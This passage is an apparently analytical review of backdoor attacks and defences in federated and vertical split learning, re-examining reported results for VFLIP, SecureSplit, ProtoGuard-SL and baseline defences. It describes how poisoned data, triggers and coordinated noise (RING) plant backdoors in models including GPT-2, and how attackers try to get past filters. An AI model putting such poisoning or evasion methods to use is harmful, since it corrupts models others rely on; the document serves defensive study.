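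The result for paraphrases depends on which test sentences Kim and colleagues counted. They treat an ASR below 50% as a failed attack, because guessing between two classes gives 50%. This threshold is right if the test includes sentences that already belong to the target class. If it excludes them, a model without a backdoor and with 90% accuracy would have an ASR of about 10%, and an ASR of 45% would mean that the backdoor often works. Their definition counts triggered inputs that the model misclassifies as the target, which suggests that they excluded sentences already in that class.

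Screening was no better than clipping against the abusive sentences. The ASR climbed to about 70% within ten rounds under both Multi-Krum and FLAME, probably because natural sentences produce updates that resemble honest ones. Wang and colleagues had found a similar result with photographs of planes. In both papers, the screening methods caught conspicuous attackers but missed those whose updates looked normal.

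Screening was also slower. For GPT-2 Medium, combining the updates took 3.9 seconds with a noise-based defence, 27 seconds with a screening one and 63 seconds with FLAME. Kim and colleagues expect the time to grow exponentially for larger models, but this seems too pessimistic. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, so ten clients require 45 comparisons, and the work in each is proportional to the number of weights. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters would take about nine minutes per round, which is inconvenient but probably short compared with the time the clients spend on training.

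FLAME succeeded and failed in the same tests as Multi-Krum, so its extra clipping and noise brought no visible benefit. Kim and colleagues still suggest following screening with light clipping or noise, to counter any attack that gets through. The order of these steps matters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, studied systems in which clients add noise for privacy before sending their updates, so the server has to screen updates that are already noisy.

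Li and colleagues first tested six filtering defences on top of DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=1$, using MNIST and 120 clients, 30 per round and 20% of them malicious. Malicious clients who skipped the noise had strong backdoors, as Naseri and colleagues had found, but their updates stood out enough for the filters to catch. Adding the noise made malicious updates look like everyone else's and let them through, but weakened the backdoors. Li and colleagues recorded the retention rate, the share of updates that survive the filter, separately for malicious and honest clients to distinguish filters that find the attackers from those that reject nearly everyone.

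They then showed that attackers can avoid this trade-off with RING, an attack in which at least two malicious clients coordinate false noise that disguises each update but cancels when the server adds the updates together. Across three image datasets and one text dataset, RING reached an average ASR of 90.3% against the six defences. Every countermeasure they tried reduced accuracy or privacy. FLAME's noise does not create this problem, because the server adds it after filtering. If clients also want privacy from the server, they must add noise before sending their updates, which leaves the server's filters with less information.

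## The 2024 VFLIP comparison in vertical split learning

In vertical split learning, the server cannot directly compare clients' embeddings because they come from different features. Cho and colleagues instead trained the server to recognise which embeddings normally occur together. Against the BadVFL and VILLAIN attacks, their defence, VFLIP, far outperformed DP-SGD, model pruning (MP), adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and added noise.

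### What the two attackers control

Two different attacks are called BadVFL. Cho and colleagues used the one that Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, not the one by Naseri and colleagues described earlier. The attacker alters only its own data, for example by putting a small white square on its half of an image. It also swaps the rest of its half for part of another image, so that only the square is associated with the target class in its data. With two parties and 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the ASR was 95.0% and clean accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 81.0% without an attack. Without the swap, the ASR was 46.2%.

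The VILLAIN attacker adds a fixed pattern to the embeddings it sends and does not change its data. The attack's strength depends on how much of the top model's input the attacker supplies. On CIFAR-10, *VILLAIN* reports an ASR of 98.7% with two participants, 98.6% with four, 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with sixteen.

Both are clean-label attacks, and Cho and colleagues ran each in two versions. In one, the attacker infers which records belong to the target class from the gradients it receives, with about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the other, the attacker knows every label.

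The attacker with labels also had a poisoning budget of 50% instead of 10%, and started after 5 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 20. The budget is presumably a share of the target class, since that class makes up only a tenth of CIFAR-10.

### How VFLIP works

VFLIP looks for mismatches between the clients' embeddings. Suppose four clients each hold a strip of every image, and the target class is "ship". During training, the attacker's trigger appears only on ships, so the other three strips always show a ship. When the attacker later uses the trigger on a picture of a frog, that strip's embedding arrives with three frog embeddings, a combination that never occurred in training.

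It uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of its input. Once the main training is over, the server trains the autoencoder on the embeddings from the last epoch, including any poisoned ones. It alternates between two exercises, predicting one client's embedding from all the others and predicting it from just one other. It then handles each new record as follows:

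1. For every pair of clients, it predicts client $i$'s embedding from client $j$'s alone and measures the distance from the embedding that client $i$ actually sent. This is the anomaly score, $s_{j\to i} = \lVert \hat h_{j\to i} - h_i\rVert_2$.
2. It counts a vote against client $i$ whenever the score exceeds $t_i = \mu_i + \rho\,\sigma_i$. Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that client's scores on the training embeddings, and $\rho$ sets how strict the test is.
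3. It removes the embedding of any client with more than $N/2$ votes, where $N$ is the number of clients.
4. The autoencoder reconstructs all the embeddings from those that remain, and the top model classifies the reconstruction.

With four clients, "more than $N/2$" means three votes, so the server removes an embedding only if it conflicts with all three others. One attacker therefore cannot get an honest client's embedding removed. With eight clients, removal takes five votes. If three attackers' embeddings are consistent with one another, the server can remove one of them only if all five honest clients vote against it.

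With two clients, VFLIP as published can never remove anything, because its rule requires more than one vote and only one is possible. Xuan and colleagues say that most real systems have two parties.

The server reconstructs the embeddings for every record, even when it has found nothing suspicious. This can remove a trigger too small to detect, but it also makes clean accuracy depend on the autoencoder's quality. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, clean accuracy was between 25% and 41% when the autoencoder was trained with only the all-but-one exercise, and between 70% and 73% when it was trained with both exercises.

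### How Cho and colleagues tuned the defences

The comparison uses five datasets: CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and Imagenette (images), NUS-WIDE (image and text features) and Bank Marketing (financial data with two classes). The main tests have four clients, one of them malicious. A second set has eight clients, including three malicious ones that know the labels and collude. Each result is an average over five random seeds, but Cho and colleagues give no standard deviations.

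The VFLIP paper tested pruning rates from 10% to 90%, and from 0.1% to 2% for ANP. For the noise defence, it increased the noise added to the embeddings until accuracy suffered. It then reported the setting with the lowest ASR that maintained accuracy, but does not specify how much accuracy loss was allowed. In the four-client tests, pruning reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 5.7 percentage points.

This rule favours the baselines, because a real server couldn't tune against the ASR, so their failures are more convincing. ANP may be an exception, because its tuning range looks too narrow. On Bank Marketing, against VILLAIN with known labels, ANP left the ASR at 100% and accuracy at 93.8%, the same as with no defence, so the server had room to prune more.

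The VFLIP paper tuned DP-SGD differently, choosing the lowest $\varepsilon$ at which training converged stably. This was 4.65 for Imagenette and NUS-WIDE, 6.35 for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, and 8.84 for Bank Marketing. These values are too high for the privacy guarantee to limit a backdoor.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, with four clients and one attacker.

| Defence | VILLAIN, labels inferred | VILLAIN, labels known | BadVFL, labels inferred | BadVFL, labels known |
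|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% / 87.0% | 75.5% / 99.8% | 77.3% / 30.6% | 76.9% / 97.5% |
| DP-SGD | 75.0% / 20.4% | 75.5% / 64.1% | 78.0% / 30.8% | 77.3% / 99.99% |
| Pruning | 75.3% / 79.2% | 74.9% / 99.8% | 75.4% / 25.6% | 74.8% / 87.1% |
| ANP | 73.4% / 64.8% | 74.1% / 99.8% | 75.5% / 28.1% | 75.4% / 96.5% |
| Embedding noise | 73.2% / 83.0% | 74.3% / 99.8% | 73.3% / 29.2% | 72.5% / 95.5% |
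| VFLIP | 75.2% / 3.2% | 73.9% / 2.8% | 75.1% / 14.0% | 75.5% / 5.5% |

VFLIP has by far the lowest ASR in every column and lowers accuracy by 1.4 to 2.2 points. Against VILLAIN, its ASR is close to that of a model with no backdoor. If the ASR excludes images of the target class, as the paper's definition suggests, a model with no backdoor and 75% accuracy would have an ASR of about 2.8%. The paper doesn't report an attack-free ASR to check this estimate against.

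The paper reports an average ASR decrease of 85.56% on CIFAR-10 and an average accuracy drop of 2.21%. These are relative changes, equivalent to drops of 72.4 percentage points in ASR and 1.7 in accuracy.

Results on the other datasets were similar. Averaged over all 20 four-client tests, the ASR was 79.3% with no defence, 78.1% with embedding noise, 76.0% with ANP, 72.6% with pruning, 58.7% with DP-SGD and 7.3% with VFLIP. The next section covers later measurements of VFLIP by Dou and colleagues and in *ProtoGuard-SL*.

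With three attackers among eight clients, VFLIP cut the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 8.1% against BadVFL and from 100% to 5.7% against VILLAIN. Accuracy fell by 4.0 and 3.1 points, respectively. None of the other defences brought the ASR below 94%. VFLIP did worst on Bank Marketing, where about 17% of the triggered records were still classified as the target class.

Pruning and ANP also failed against VILLAIN in the paper that introduced the attack. *VILLAIN* reports that moderate pruning left the ASR high, while heavier pruning damaged the model as well as the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, ANP lowered accuracy along with the ASR. In both papers, the server could prune only its own few layers, whereas Wu and Wang tested ANP on whole networks.

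### Why DP-SGD's result depends on the attack

DP-SGD was a fairly good defence in the first column, where it cut the ASR from 87.0% to 20.4% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, but it left an ASR of 99.99% against BadVFL with known labels.

Gradient noise can hinder a malicious client in two ways, the first of which is by hiding the labels. Xuan and colleagues, whose attacker relied on gradients to find the target class, found that enough noise cut BadVFL's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 30% with a negligible loss of accuracy. But on ImageNet, a noise level that stopped the attack also lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points. Hiding labels probably played little part in Cho and colleagues' tests, because label inference on CIFAR-10 was 88.2% accurate with DP-SGD and 89.3% without it. *VILLAIN* likewise reports that its label inference stayed effective until $\varepsilon$ fell below 1, by which point clean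 accuracy was also falling. Hiding the labels does not hinder an attacker who already knows them.

DP-SGD also limits each poisoned record's influence, but this helps less as the number of poisoned records grows. The attacker with known labels poisoned five times as many records and trained for 45 epochs instead of 30, which gave about 7.5 times as many poisoned examples. VILLAIN's attack success rate against DP-SGD rose from 20.4% to 64.1%. Cho and colleagues also varied the poisoning budget from 10% to 90% and found that DP-SGD restrained VILLAIN to some extent at small budgets but failed at large ones.

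This doesn't explain why DP-SGD was useless against BadVFL, and the paper offers no reason. One possibility is that BadVFL's trigger passes through the attacker's bottom model, which can learn over many epochs to turn it into a strong signal. VILLAIN adds a pattern of limited size directly to the embedding, so the top model has to learn to respond to it. DP-SGD raised the ASR in six of the 20 four-client tests, five of them with BadVFL. On Imagenette with inferred labels, the ASR rose from 61.0% to 78.0%.

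Chance also has a large effect. Chen, Xiang and colleagues, in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, tested DP-SGD against VILLAIN with two clients and 5% poisoning. On CIFAR-10 the ASR was 22.6%, close to Cho and colleagues' 20.4%, but the standard deviation over five runs was 38.7 points, as would happen if the backdoor failed in four runs and worked almost perfectly in the fifth. On the other three datasets, the ASR under DP-SGD was above 99%. Cho and colleagues' 20.4% could also be an average of very different runs, in which case a server that trains its model once could end up with a much higher ASR.

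### Why a weak attack tells little about a defence

With no defence, BadVFL with inferred labels reached an ASR of only 30.6% on CIFAR-10, so low ASRs under the defences are little evidence that the defences work. The same was true of the Neurotoxin test with a single malicious client. Pruning did five points better than no defence, but without standard deviations it is impossible to tell whether the difference is due to chance.

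The attack was probably weak because of the set-up. Cho and colleagues used a three-layer top model and gave the attacker a quarter of each image, while Xuan and colleagues used a single layer and gave the attacker half. Xuan and colleagues also found that BadVFL became weaker on CIFAR-10 as they added layers. The amount of poisoning is a less likely cause, because 10% of the target class is 1% of CIFAR-10, the same share that Xuan and colleagues used.

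VFLIP's worst result on CIFAR-10 also came against this attack, with an ASR of 14.0%. A half-learned trigger may be harder for it to detect. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the size of an embedding separates triggered records from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was close to 1 for attacks that worked and 0.6 to 0.7 for those with an ASR below 20%.

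Zhao and colleagues also ran nine attacks with the same training settings, instead of each attack's original settings. VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 9.99% under the shared settings. A model with no backdoor would score the same, because they count triggered images of all ten classes.

### The attack designed against VFLIP

An obvious weak point of VFLIP is that its autoencoder learns from embeddings supplied by the clients, including the attacker. Cho and colleagues tested an attacker who exploits this. In the last epoch, the attacker also puts the trigger on some records of other classes, so the autoencoder learns to accept the combination it should flag. But those records keep their correct labels on the server, so the top model also learns to ignore the trigger. As the attacker did this more often, the ASR under VFLIP rose slightly, while the ASR with no defence fell sharply.

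This is good evidence that this tactic fails, since the backdoor stops working before the attacker fools the autoencoder. But the test is narrow, because the attacker varies only how often it adds the trigger to other classes and does not redesign the trigger to avoid detection. Cho and colleagues separately varied the strength of VILLAIN's trigger from 0.1 to 4.5, and VFLIP did better than the other defences throughout, which rules out evading VFLIP simply by making the trigger fainter.

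An attacker acting alone would also find it hard to do much better, because it cannot see the other clients' embeddings and so cannot calculate its own anomaly score. Colluding attackers are in a stronger position. Three attackers among eight clients would know three of the embeddings and would need only one honest client not to vote against them. An adaptive attack by such a group would be a harder test of VFLIP.

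### Detecting triggers at test time

VFLIP acts at inference, when the attacker has to send its trigger through the server. *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, December 2025) presents another test-time method, GBD. It uses the link between triggered records and the target class, and the difference between the model's responses to clean and triggered records, rather than checking clients' embeddings against each other. GBD combines two measures, class activation probability and class activation contribution, to estimate how likely a record is to carry a trigger. Yuan and colleagues report high detection accuracy on images and tabular data.

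Zhao and colleagues independently tested GBD and VFLIP on five datasets whose features come from naturally separate sources. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, which gives small classes the same weight as large ones, and averaged ASR over nine attacks and every possible target class. A model that ignores the trigger therefore has an ASR of exactly $1/K$ with $K$ classes. Each cell gives accuracy, then ASR.

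| Dataset | ASR if the trigger has no effect | No defence | VFLIP | GBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (4 classes) | 25.0% | 63.7% / 37.3% | 18.7% / 30.6% | 60.9% / 21.2% |
| KUHAR (18 classes) | 5.6% | 62.8% / 20.5% | 0.3% / 6.2% | 60.0% / 15.2% |
| PTB-XL (5 classes) | 20.0% | 41.9% / 49.5% | 5.1% / 24.4% | 40.5% / 30.1% |
| Vehicle (3 classes) | 33.3% | 83.7% / 73.7% | 22.4% / 33.6% | 81.1% / 37.6% |
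| NUS-WIDE (2 classes) | 50.0% | 78.1% / 82.8% | 41.9% / 50.0% | 74.0% / 71.8% |

VFLIP's low ASRs here are not evidence of a good defence, because a model that gave every record the same answer would also score $1/K$. VFLIP's accuracy suggests that it came close to doing so. The likely cause is its autoencoder, since Zhao and colleagues reused each defence's CIFAR-10 settings on all the datasets, and an autoencoder that reconstructs embeddings badly spoils every prediction. The results are poor evidence about how well VFLIP detects attackers, but they do suggest that it needs tuning for each new dataset.

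GBD performs better. It lowers accuracy by 1.4 to 4.1 points. On Vehicle it reduces the ASR from 73.7% to 37.6%, close to the 33.3% of a model unaffected by the trigger. It removes all of the excess ASR over such a model on Satellite, but only about a third of it on KUHAR and NUS-WIDE.

GBD did not restore the correct answers on Vehicle, where the macro-F1 on triggered records was 32.1% with GBD and 35.7% with no defence. The server can't simply drop a client it suspects, because the top model needs every client's embedding. VFLIP's reconstruction step is meant to solve this problem, but Cho and colleagues measured only clean accuracy and ASR, not how often the step restores the correct answer.

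## The same baselines measured again: SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL

*SecureSplit* and *ProtoGuard-SL*, both from 2026, tested VFLIP again as a baseline for new filters, along with noise, pruning and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). Against the VILLAIN attack on CIFAR-10, VFLIP's attack success rate (ASR) was about 3% when Cho and colleagues measured it, 17% in *SecureSplit* and 35% in *ProtoGuard-SL*. The two 2026 papers share an author, Zhihao Dou, so they are not fully independent.

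With both new filters, the server discards suspicious records during training, before the top model learns from them, whereas VFLIP checks embeddings at inference. Discarding a record also throws away the honest clients' embeddings for it.

### How SecureSplit filters records

The server joins the clients' embeddings for record $k$ into one vector, $E_k$. A stealthy trigger moves this vector only slightly, so SecureSplit first transforms the vectors to make small differences larger:

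1. Compress the vectors with UMAP, an algorithm that maps points into fewer dimensions while keeping neighbours close together. The default is two dimensions.
2. Expand the result to the original number of dimensions with a polynomial kernel, which combines the compressed values nonlinearly. Call the new vectors $\bar E_k$.
3. Take the median of each coordinate to get a central point, $\Lambda$, and find the smallest radius $R$ around it that contains at least half of the vectors.
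4. Widen the radius to $R_{\text{adp}} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha+\sigma}\right)R$, where $\sigma$ is the variance of the vectors and $\alpha$ is a constant, 1.5 by default.
5. Keep the records with $\lVert \bar E_k - \Lambda\rVert_2 \le R_{\text{adp}}$ and discard the others.

Suppose eight vectors lie at distances 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 20 from the median. Half of them lie within a radius of 3. If the variance is 0.5, the server multiplies this radius by 1.5 and keeps the five vectors within 4.5. If the variance is 3.5, it multiplies the radius by 1.2 and keeps four. Dou and colleagues reason that poisoning increases the variance, so the filter should be stricter when the variance is high. But variance also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If every value doubled, the filter would become stricter even without an attack.

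Much of the defence's effect comes from the transformation. When Dou and colleagues kept the half of the untransformed embeddings nearest the median, VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 61%, compared with 6% for the full method. Replacing UMAP with principal component analysis, a simpler way to compress data, gave 25%.

The filter uses one centre for all ten classes and ignores the labels, although the server has them, so a class whose embeddings lie far from the centre could lose most of its records. This apparently did not happen on CIFAR-10, since clean accuracy stayed at 85%, but Dou and colleagues do not report how many honest records the filter rejected.

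The SecureSplit paper also tests an attacker who knows the median and the radius and searches for the strongest trigger that stays within that radius. The ASR was 79% with no defence and 8% with SecureSplit. This drop is hard to interpret because the search is meant to get poisoned records past the filter. Either the triggers that passed were too weak to plant a backdoor, or the server's fresh transformation in each round disrupted the attacker's calculation. The paper does not report the strength of the triggers the search found, which would help distinguish these explanations.

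### How ProtoGuard-SL filters records

ProtoGuard-SL does use the labels. For each class $c$, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the embeddings with that label, which gives a typical member, or prototype, $p_c$. It then describes every record by how closely its embedding points in the direction of each prototype:

$$v_k = [\cos(E_k, p_1), \cos(E_k, p_2), \dots, \cos(E_k, p_{|\mathcal C|})]$$

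On CIFAR-10, this consistency vector has ten entries. A clean picture of a ship should have a high value for "ship", and perhaps a fairly high one for "plane". A trigger should disturb this pattern even if the embedding still looks most like a ship. The server takes the median pattern of each class, $\mu_c$, and scores a record by its distance from the pattern for its own label:

$$s_k = \lVert v_k - \mu_{y_k}\rVert_2$$

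Finally, it ranks the scores within each class. If class $c$ has $n_c$ records, and $r_k$ of them (counting record $k$ itself) score at least as high as record $k$, then

$$p_k = \frac{r_k + 1}{n_c + 1}$$

and the server keeps the record only if $p_k > \alpha$. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with SecureSplit's constant.) In a class of 99 records, the most unusual one gets $p = 0.02$, the next 0.03, and the most typical 1.00. With a cut-off of 0.5, the server discards the 49 most unusual records and keeps 50.

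The formula comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method in which $\alpha$ is normally the share of good data the user is willing to reject by mistake, often 5%. The user normally ranks new data against a separate set known to be good. ProtoGuard-SL ranks each class against itself, so it discards a share of about $\alpha$ from every class even when there is no attack. At the default of 0.5, it discards about half of the training data in each round.

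*ProtoGuard-SL* reports results on CIFAR-10 for four cut-offs. Each cell in the last three columns gives clean accuracy, then ASR. In the SplitNN attack, the malicious client replaces its embedding with a fixed trigger vector.

| Cut-off $\alpha$ | Discarded from a class of 99 | VILLAIN | SplitNN attack | BadVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29 | 74% / 68% | 74% / 69% | 82% / 46% |
| 0.5 | 49 | 83% / 6% | 85% / 5% | 84% / 3% |
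| 0.7 | 69 | 82% / 5% | 82% / 7% | 83% / 4% |
| 0.9 | 89 | 57% / 9% | 52% / 4% | 52% / 3% |

The sudden fall in ASR between 0.3 and 0.5 may come from the amount of poisoning. If the 5% poison rate applies to all 50,000 training images, the attacker poisoned 2,500 images, which is half of the target class, because VILLAIN puts its trigger only on records of that class. A cut-off of 0.3 removes about 1,500 images from the class, so at least 1,000 poisoned ones remain. A cut-off of 0.5 can remove them all. But if half of the class carried the trigger, the median would no longer represent the clean half, and the filter could just as easily discard clean images.

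The 5% could instead be a share of the target class, which would be 250 images. In that case, at a cut-off of 0.3, the filter discarded six times as many images as the attacker had poisoned. The ASR was still 68%, so the ranking must have missed many of the poisoned images. The paper does not specify which reading is right.

The best cut-off therefore probably depends on how much the attacker poisons, which a server does not know. A server could not find the best cut-off by repeating this experiment, because it cannot measure the ASR. It could measure clean accuracy, which in this table is also highest at 0.5 for all three attacks. This favours the method, but a server would see the same peak in other conditions only if the attack behaved similarly.

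SecureSplit's design was also chosen using the dataset and attacks behind its headline results. Dou and colleagues compared four ways of compressing the embeddings and three ways of expanding them on CIFAR-10, by accuracy and ASR, and SecureSplit uses the pair with the lowest ASR against VILLAIN. This choice probably did not matter much, because SecureSplit's ASRs on MNIST, CINIC-10 and Imagenette are also low. None of the three attacks on ProtoGuard-SL was designed to get past it, so its low ASRs are weaker evidence that it works than SecureSplit's are.

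### Three measurements side by side

All three papers tested VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 with four clients, one of them malicious. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR. Cho and colleagues' results have a column for each version of their attacker.

| Defence | Cho and colleagues, labels inferred | Cho and colleagues, labels known | Dou and colleagues | *ProtoGuard-SL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% / 87.0% | 75.5% / 99.8% | 84% / 76% | 80% / 92% |
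| "DP" | 75.0% / 20.4% | 75.5% / 64.1% | 83% / 57% | 74% / 77% |
| Pruning | 75.3% / 79.2% | 74.9% / 99.8% | 80% / 67% | 74% / 67% |
| ANP | 73.4% / 64.8% | 74.1% / 99.8% | 82% / 48% | 77% / 66% |
| VFLIP | 75.2% / 3.2% | 73.9% / 2.8% | 76% / 17% | 65% / 35% |
| SecureSplit | – | – | 85% / 6% | – |
| ProtoGuard-SL | – | – | – | 83% / 6% |

VFLIP has a lower ASR than DP, pruning and ANP in every column, but the order of the other three varies between papers. DP is the best of them for Cho and colleagues and the worst in *ProtoGuard-SL*, while ANP ranges from useless against an attacker with known labels to the best of the three for Dou and colleagues. ANP looks worse still in a fourth measurement, from *FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026), which tested it against VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 with two clients. With ANP, clean accuracy was 52.5% and ASR was 87.5%, compared with 72.3% and 91.0% for no defence.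 Cho and colleagues would have excluded that result, because they accepted only settings that maintained accuracy.

Nobody has compared the two new filters directly. *ProtoGuard-SL* cites SecureSplit but leaves it out of its comparison, and the 6% ASRs reported for the two filters come from different attack settings.

BadVFL would be a poor choice for a table like this because two attacks share that name, and the two later papers cite Naseri and colleagues' instead of Xuan and colleagues'. Both attacks infer labels and put a trigger in the client's own data, but they link the trigger to the target class in different ways.

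### Settings that differ

| Setting | Cho and colleagues | Dou and colleagues | *ProtoGuard-SL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' bottom models | VGG-19 (convolutional) | Four fully connected layers | Four fully connected layers |
| Length of training | 50 epochs | 120 rounds | 80 rounds |
| Poisoning starts | Epoch 20, or 5 with known labels | Round 80 | Round 20 |
| Poison rate | 10%, or 50% with known labels | 1% | 5% |
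| Trigger strength | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Repeated runs | Mean of five | None reported | None reported |

The poison rates differ less than the reported percentages do. Cho and colleagues' percentages seem to be shares of the target class, which on CIFAR-10 would make them 1% and 5% of all the training data. The other two papers use the same rates if their percentages are shares of all the data.

Poison rate and trigger strength are unlikely to explain why VFLIP's ASR is so much higher in the later papers. Cho and colleagues found that VFLIP's results were stable for poisoning budgets from 10% to 90%, and that its lead held over a range of trigger strengths that includes both 1 and 4.

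Differences in the bottom models account for only part of the gap. *ProtoGuard-SL* repeated the test with VGG-19, the network that Cho and colleagues used, and VFLIP's ASR was still 27%. Dou and colleagues used VGG-19 on CINIC-10 and Imagenette and measured ASRs of 16% and 15% for VFLIP. Cho and colleagues had measured 3.7% and 2.9% on the same datasets with inferred labels.

A better explanation is that VFLIP's autoencoder fit the training data less well in the later tests. A poor fit would lower clean accuracy even without an attack, and VFLIP lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in Cho and colleagues' tests, 8 in Dou and colleagues' and 15 in *ProtoGuard-SL*. It would also raise the ASR, because larger errors on the training data loosen VFLIP's detection threshold.

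Cho and colleagues give the autoencoder's learning rates, number of epochs and threshold setting. Dou and colleagues do not report these settings, and neither does the main text of *ProtoGuard-SL*, so readers cannot check this explanation. Researchers usually have more reason to tune their own defence than a rival's, which probably makes VFLIP look too good in its own paper and too bad in the other two.

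There is also reason to doubt the later papers' descriptions of their bottom models. Fully connected networks usually do much worse than convolutional ones on photographs. Yet four fully connected layers reached undefended accuracies of 84% and 80%, higher than the 77% that Cho and colleagues got from VGG-19. In *ProtoGuard-SL*, switching from the fully connected network to VGG-19 added only three points. Neither paper comments on this. Either the networks had a feature that the papers leave out, or the description of the architecture is wrong.

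### Baselines that share only a name

The "DP" row in the table mixes different defences. Cho and colleagues ran DP-SGD with an $\varepsilon$ of 6.35. In their appendix, Dou and colleagues describe "DP" as Gaussian noise that the server adds to the joined embeddings during training. They mention no clipping and give no $\varepsilon$. Without a limit on embedding length, there is no bound on how much one record can change the result, so no $\varepsilon$ could be calculated.

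This "DP" is much closer to a baseline that Cho and colleagues list separately, which adds noise to the embeddings and left an ASR of 83.0% with inferred labels. Noise is also poorly suited to stopping this attack. Cho and colleagues describe VILLAIN as scaling its trigger to the spread of the embedding values, so a strength of 4 shifts the chosen values by about four standard deviations. Enough noise to hide that shift would also hide most of the honest information. *ProtoGuard-SL* cites the original DP-SGD paper for its "DP" but does not describe what the server did, so it is unclear which of the two versions produced its 77%.

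Dou and colleagues' version of pruning is even further from the original. They cite *Fine-Pruning*, in which Liu and colleagues remove the neurons that are least active on clean data and then briefly retrain the network. Dou and colleagues' server instead sets the largest weights in each layer of the top model to zero and does no retraining. This resembles the step that Wu, Zhu and colleagues added to their federated defence, and it tests a different idea from fine-pruning about where backdoors are stored. The 67% ASR under this defence is therefore little evidence of how well fine-pruning works.

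ANP here removes individual weights, whereas Wu and Wang removed whole neurons. Multi-Krum changes even more. In federated learning, it compares clients' updates to find outliers, but here the server applies it to the joined embeddings, so it compares records and keeps those with the closest neighbours. Records from different classes, such as frogs and ships, need not be close together, so the method favours whichever records form tight groups. Its clean accuracy was 77%, against 84% with no defence.

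Vertical split learning gives the server no access to the bottom models, so defences must be adapted to it, but the tables list the adapted defences only under their old names. A reader who combines the three papers would conclude that DP's ASR ranges from 20% to 77% on the same task, when part of that range comes from comparing different methods. Dou and colleagues also don't report how much noise they added or what share of the weights they removed, so readers can't tell whether a stronger setting would have worked.

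### Accuracy above the undefended model

Both new filters improve clean accuracy over the undefended CIFAR-10 model. SecureSplit improves it under four of the five attacks in its main comparison, by up to five points, and ties under the fifth. ProtoGuard-SL improves it under all three attacks, by 3, 5 and 8 points, while discarding half of the training data.

A defence can legitimately raise clean accuracy if the poisoning lowered it, because removing the poisoned records repairs the damage. At most, this recovers the accuracy of a model trained without an attacker. Neither paper reports that baseline, so readers can't tell whether 85% is a full recovery or more than such a model could reach.

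ProtoGuard-SL's results for different cut-offs don't fit this explanation well. Against VILLAIN, the undefended model had 80% accuracy with all of the poisoned records in its training data. Discarding 30% of each class lowered this to 74%, and discarding 50% raised it to 83%. If poison were the main cause of the lost accuracy, removing some of it should have raised accuracy a little, and if the main cause were the loss of training data, discarding 50% should have lowered accuracy further.

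Chance may account for some of these differences. Each figure appears to come from a single run, and other results in Dou and colleagues' table suggest that runs vary a lot. On Imagenette against BadVFL, the ASR was 43% with no defence, but 57% with "DP", 62% with pruning and 65% with a clustering filter called HDBSCAN. These defences could have strengthened the backdoor, but large random variation is at least as likely. A gain of one or two points in accuracy could therefore easily be chance. The fall in ASR from 76% to 6% is more convincing, particularly because SecureSplit's ASR on CIFAR-10 stays below 10% against all five attacks when one client is malicious.

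An attack-free row would also show whether SecureSplit's 6% ASR is good. A model with no backdoor and 85% accuracy would score about 1.7% if the ASR excludes images of the target class, and about 10%, higher than SecureSplit, if it includes them. Neither paper states which images it counted.

### Bank Marketing and the commonest answer

The third dataset in *ProtoGuard-SL* is Bank Marketing, which records phone calls by a Portuguese bank. The model has to predict whether a customer will open a term deposit. The classes are very unequal, as 39,922 of the 45,211 records, or 88.3%, are for customers who said no (Cortez and Moro, 2015, *bank-marketing*). The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* page also lists a version with 41,188 records from the same campaigns, which should have a similar balance.

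A program that always answers "no" would therefore have a clean accuracy of about 88%. *ProtoGuard-SL* reports 18 accuracies on this dataset, for six defences (counting no defence) against three attacks:

| Model | Clean accuracy across the three attacks |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no", original class balance | 88.3% |
| No defence | 82–84% |
| DP | 78–82% |
| Pruning | 75–77% |
| ANP | 75–77% |
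| VFLIP | 69–73% |
| ProtoGuard-SL | 82–86% |

None of them beats the program that always answers "no". If the attacker's target class is "yes", that program also has an ASR of 0%, lower than ProtoGuard-SL's 5% to 8%.

The comparison would be unfair if the researchers had balanced the classes first, since always giving one answer would then be right only half the time. Cho and colleagues apparently did balance them. In one of their tests the autoencoder failed, and in three cases out of four accuracy was almost exactly 50% and ASR was 0% or 100%, as would happen if the model gave the same answer to every input in a balanced test set. (These rows are labelled NUS-WIDE, another dataset, but their other figures match Bank Marketing, so the two labels look swapped.) The accuracies of about 94% that Cho and colleagues report are therefore well above the 50% that always giving one answer would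 score.

*ProtoGuard-SL* does not mention balancing the classes, and its figures are possible with or without it. Against VILLAIN, the defended model had 85% accuracy and an ASR of 8%. If the target class is "yes", the ASR counts only customers who said no, and the trigger no longer has any effect, then the model is right about 92% of the customers who said no. With the original class balance, an overall accuracy of 85% would mean that it finds only 32% of the customers who said yes, which would make it nearly useless to the bank. With equal classes, it would find 78%, which would be quite good.

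The results of Hu and colleagues show how much this matters when the original balance is kept. Their undefended model had 89.8% accuracy against VILLAIN, less than two points above a model that always answers "no". Three defences, including their own, reached 88.1% or 88.2% accuracy with an ASR of 0.0%, which is what the always-"no" model would score. Hu and colleagues' combined measure, which rewards a low ASR and preserved accuracy, gives all three defences about 99 out of 100, and it would give the always-"no" model the same score. Macro-F1, which Zhao and colleagues used to test VFLIP, would show the difference, because a model that never answers "yes" scores zero on that class.

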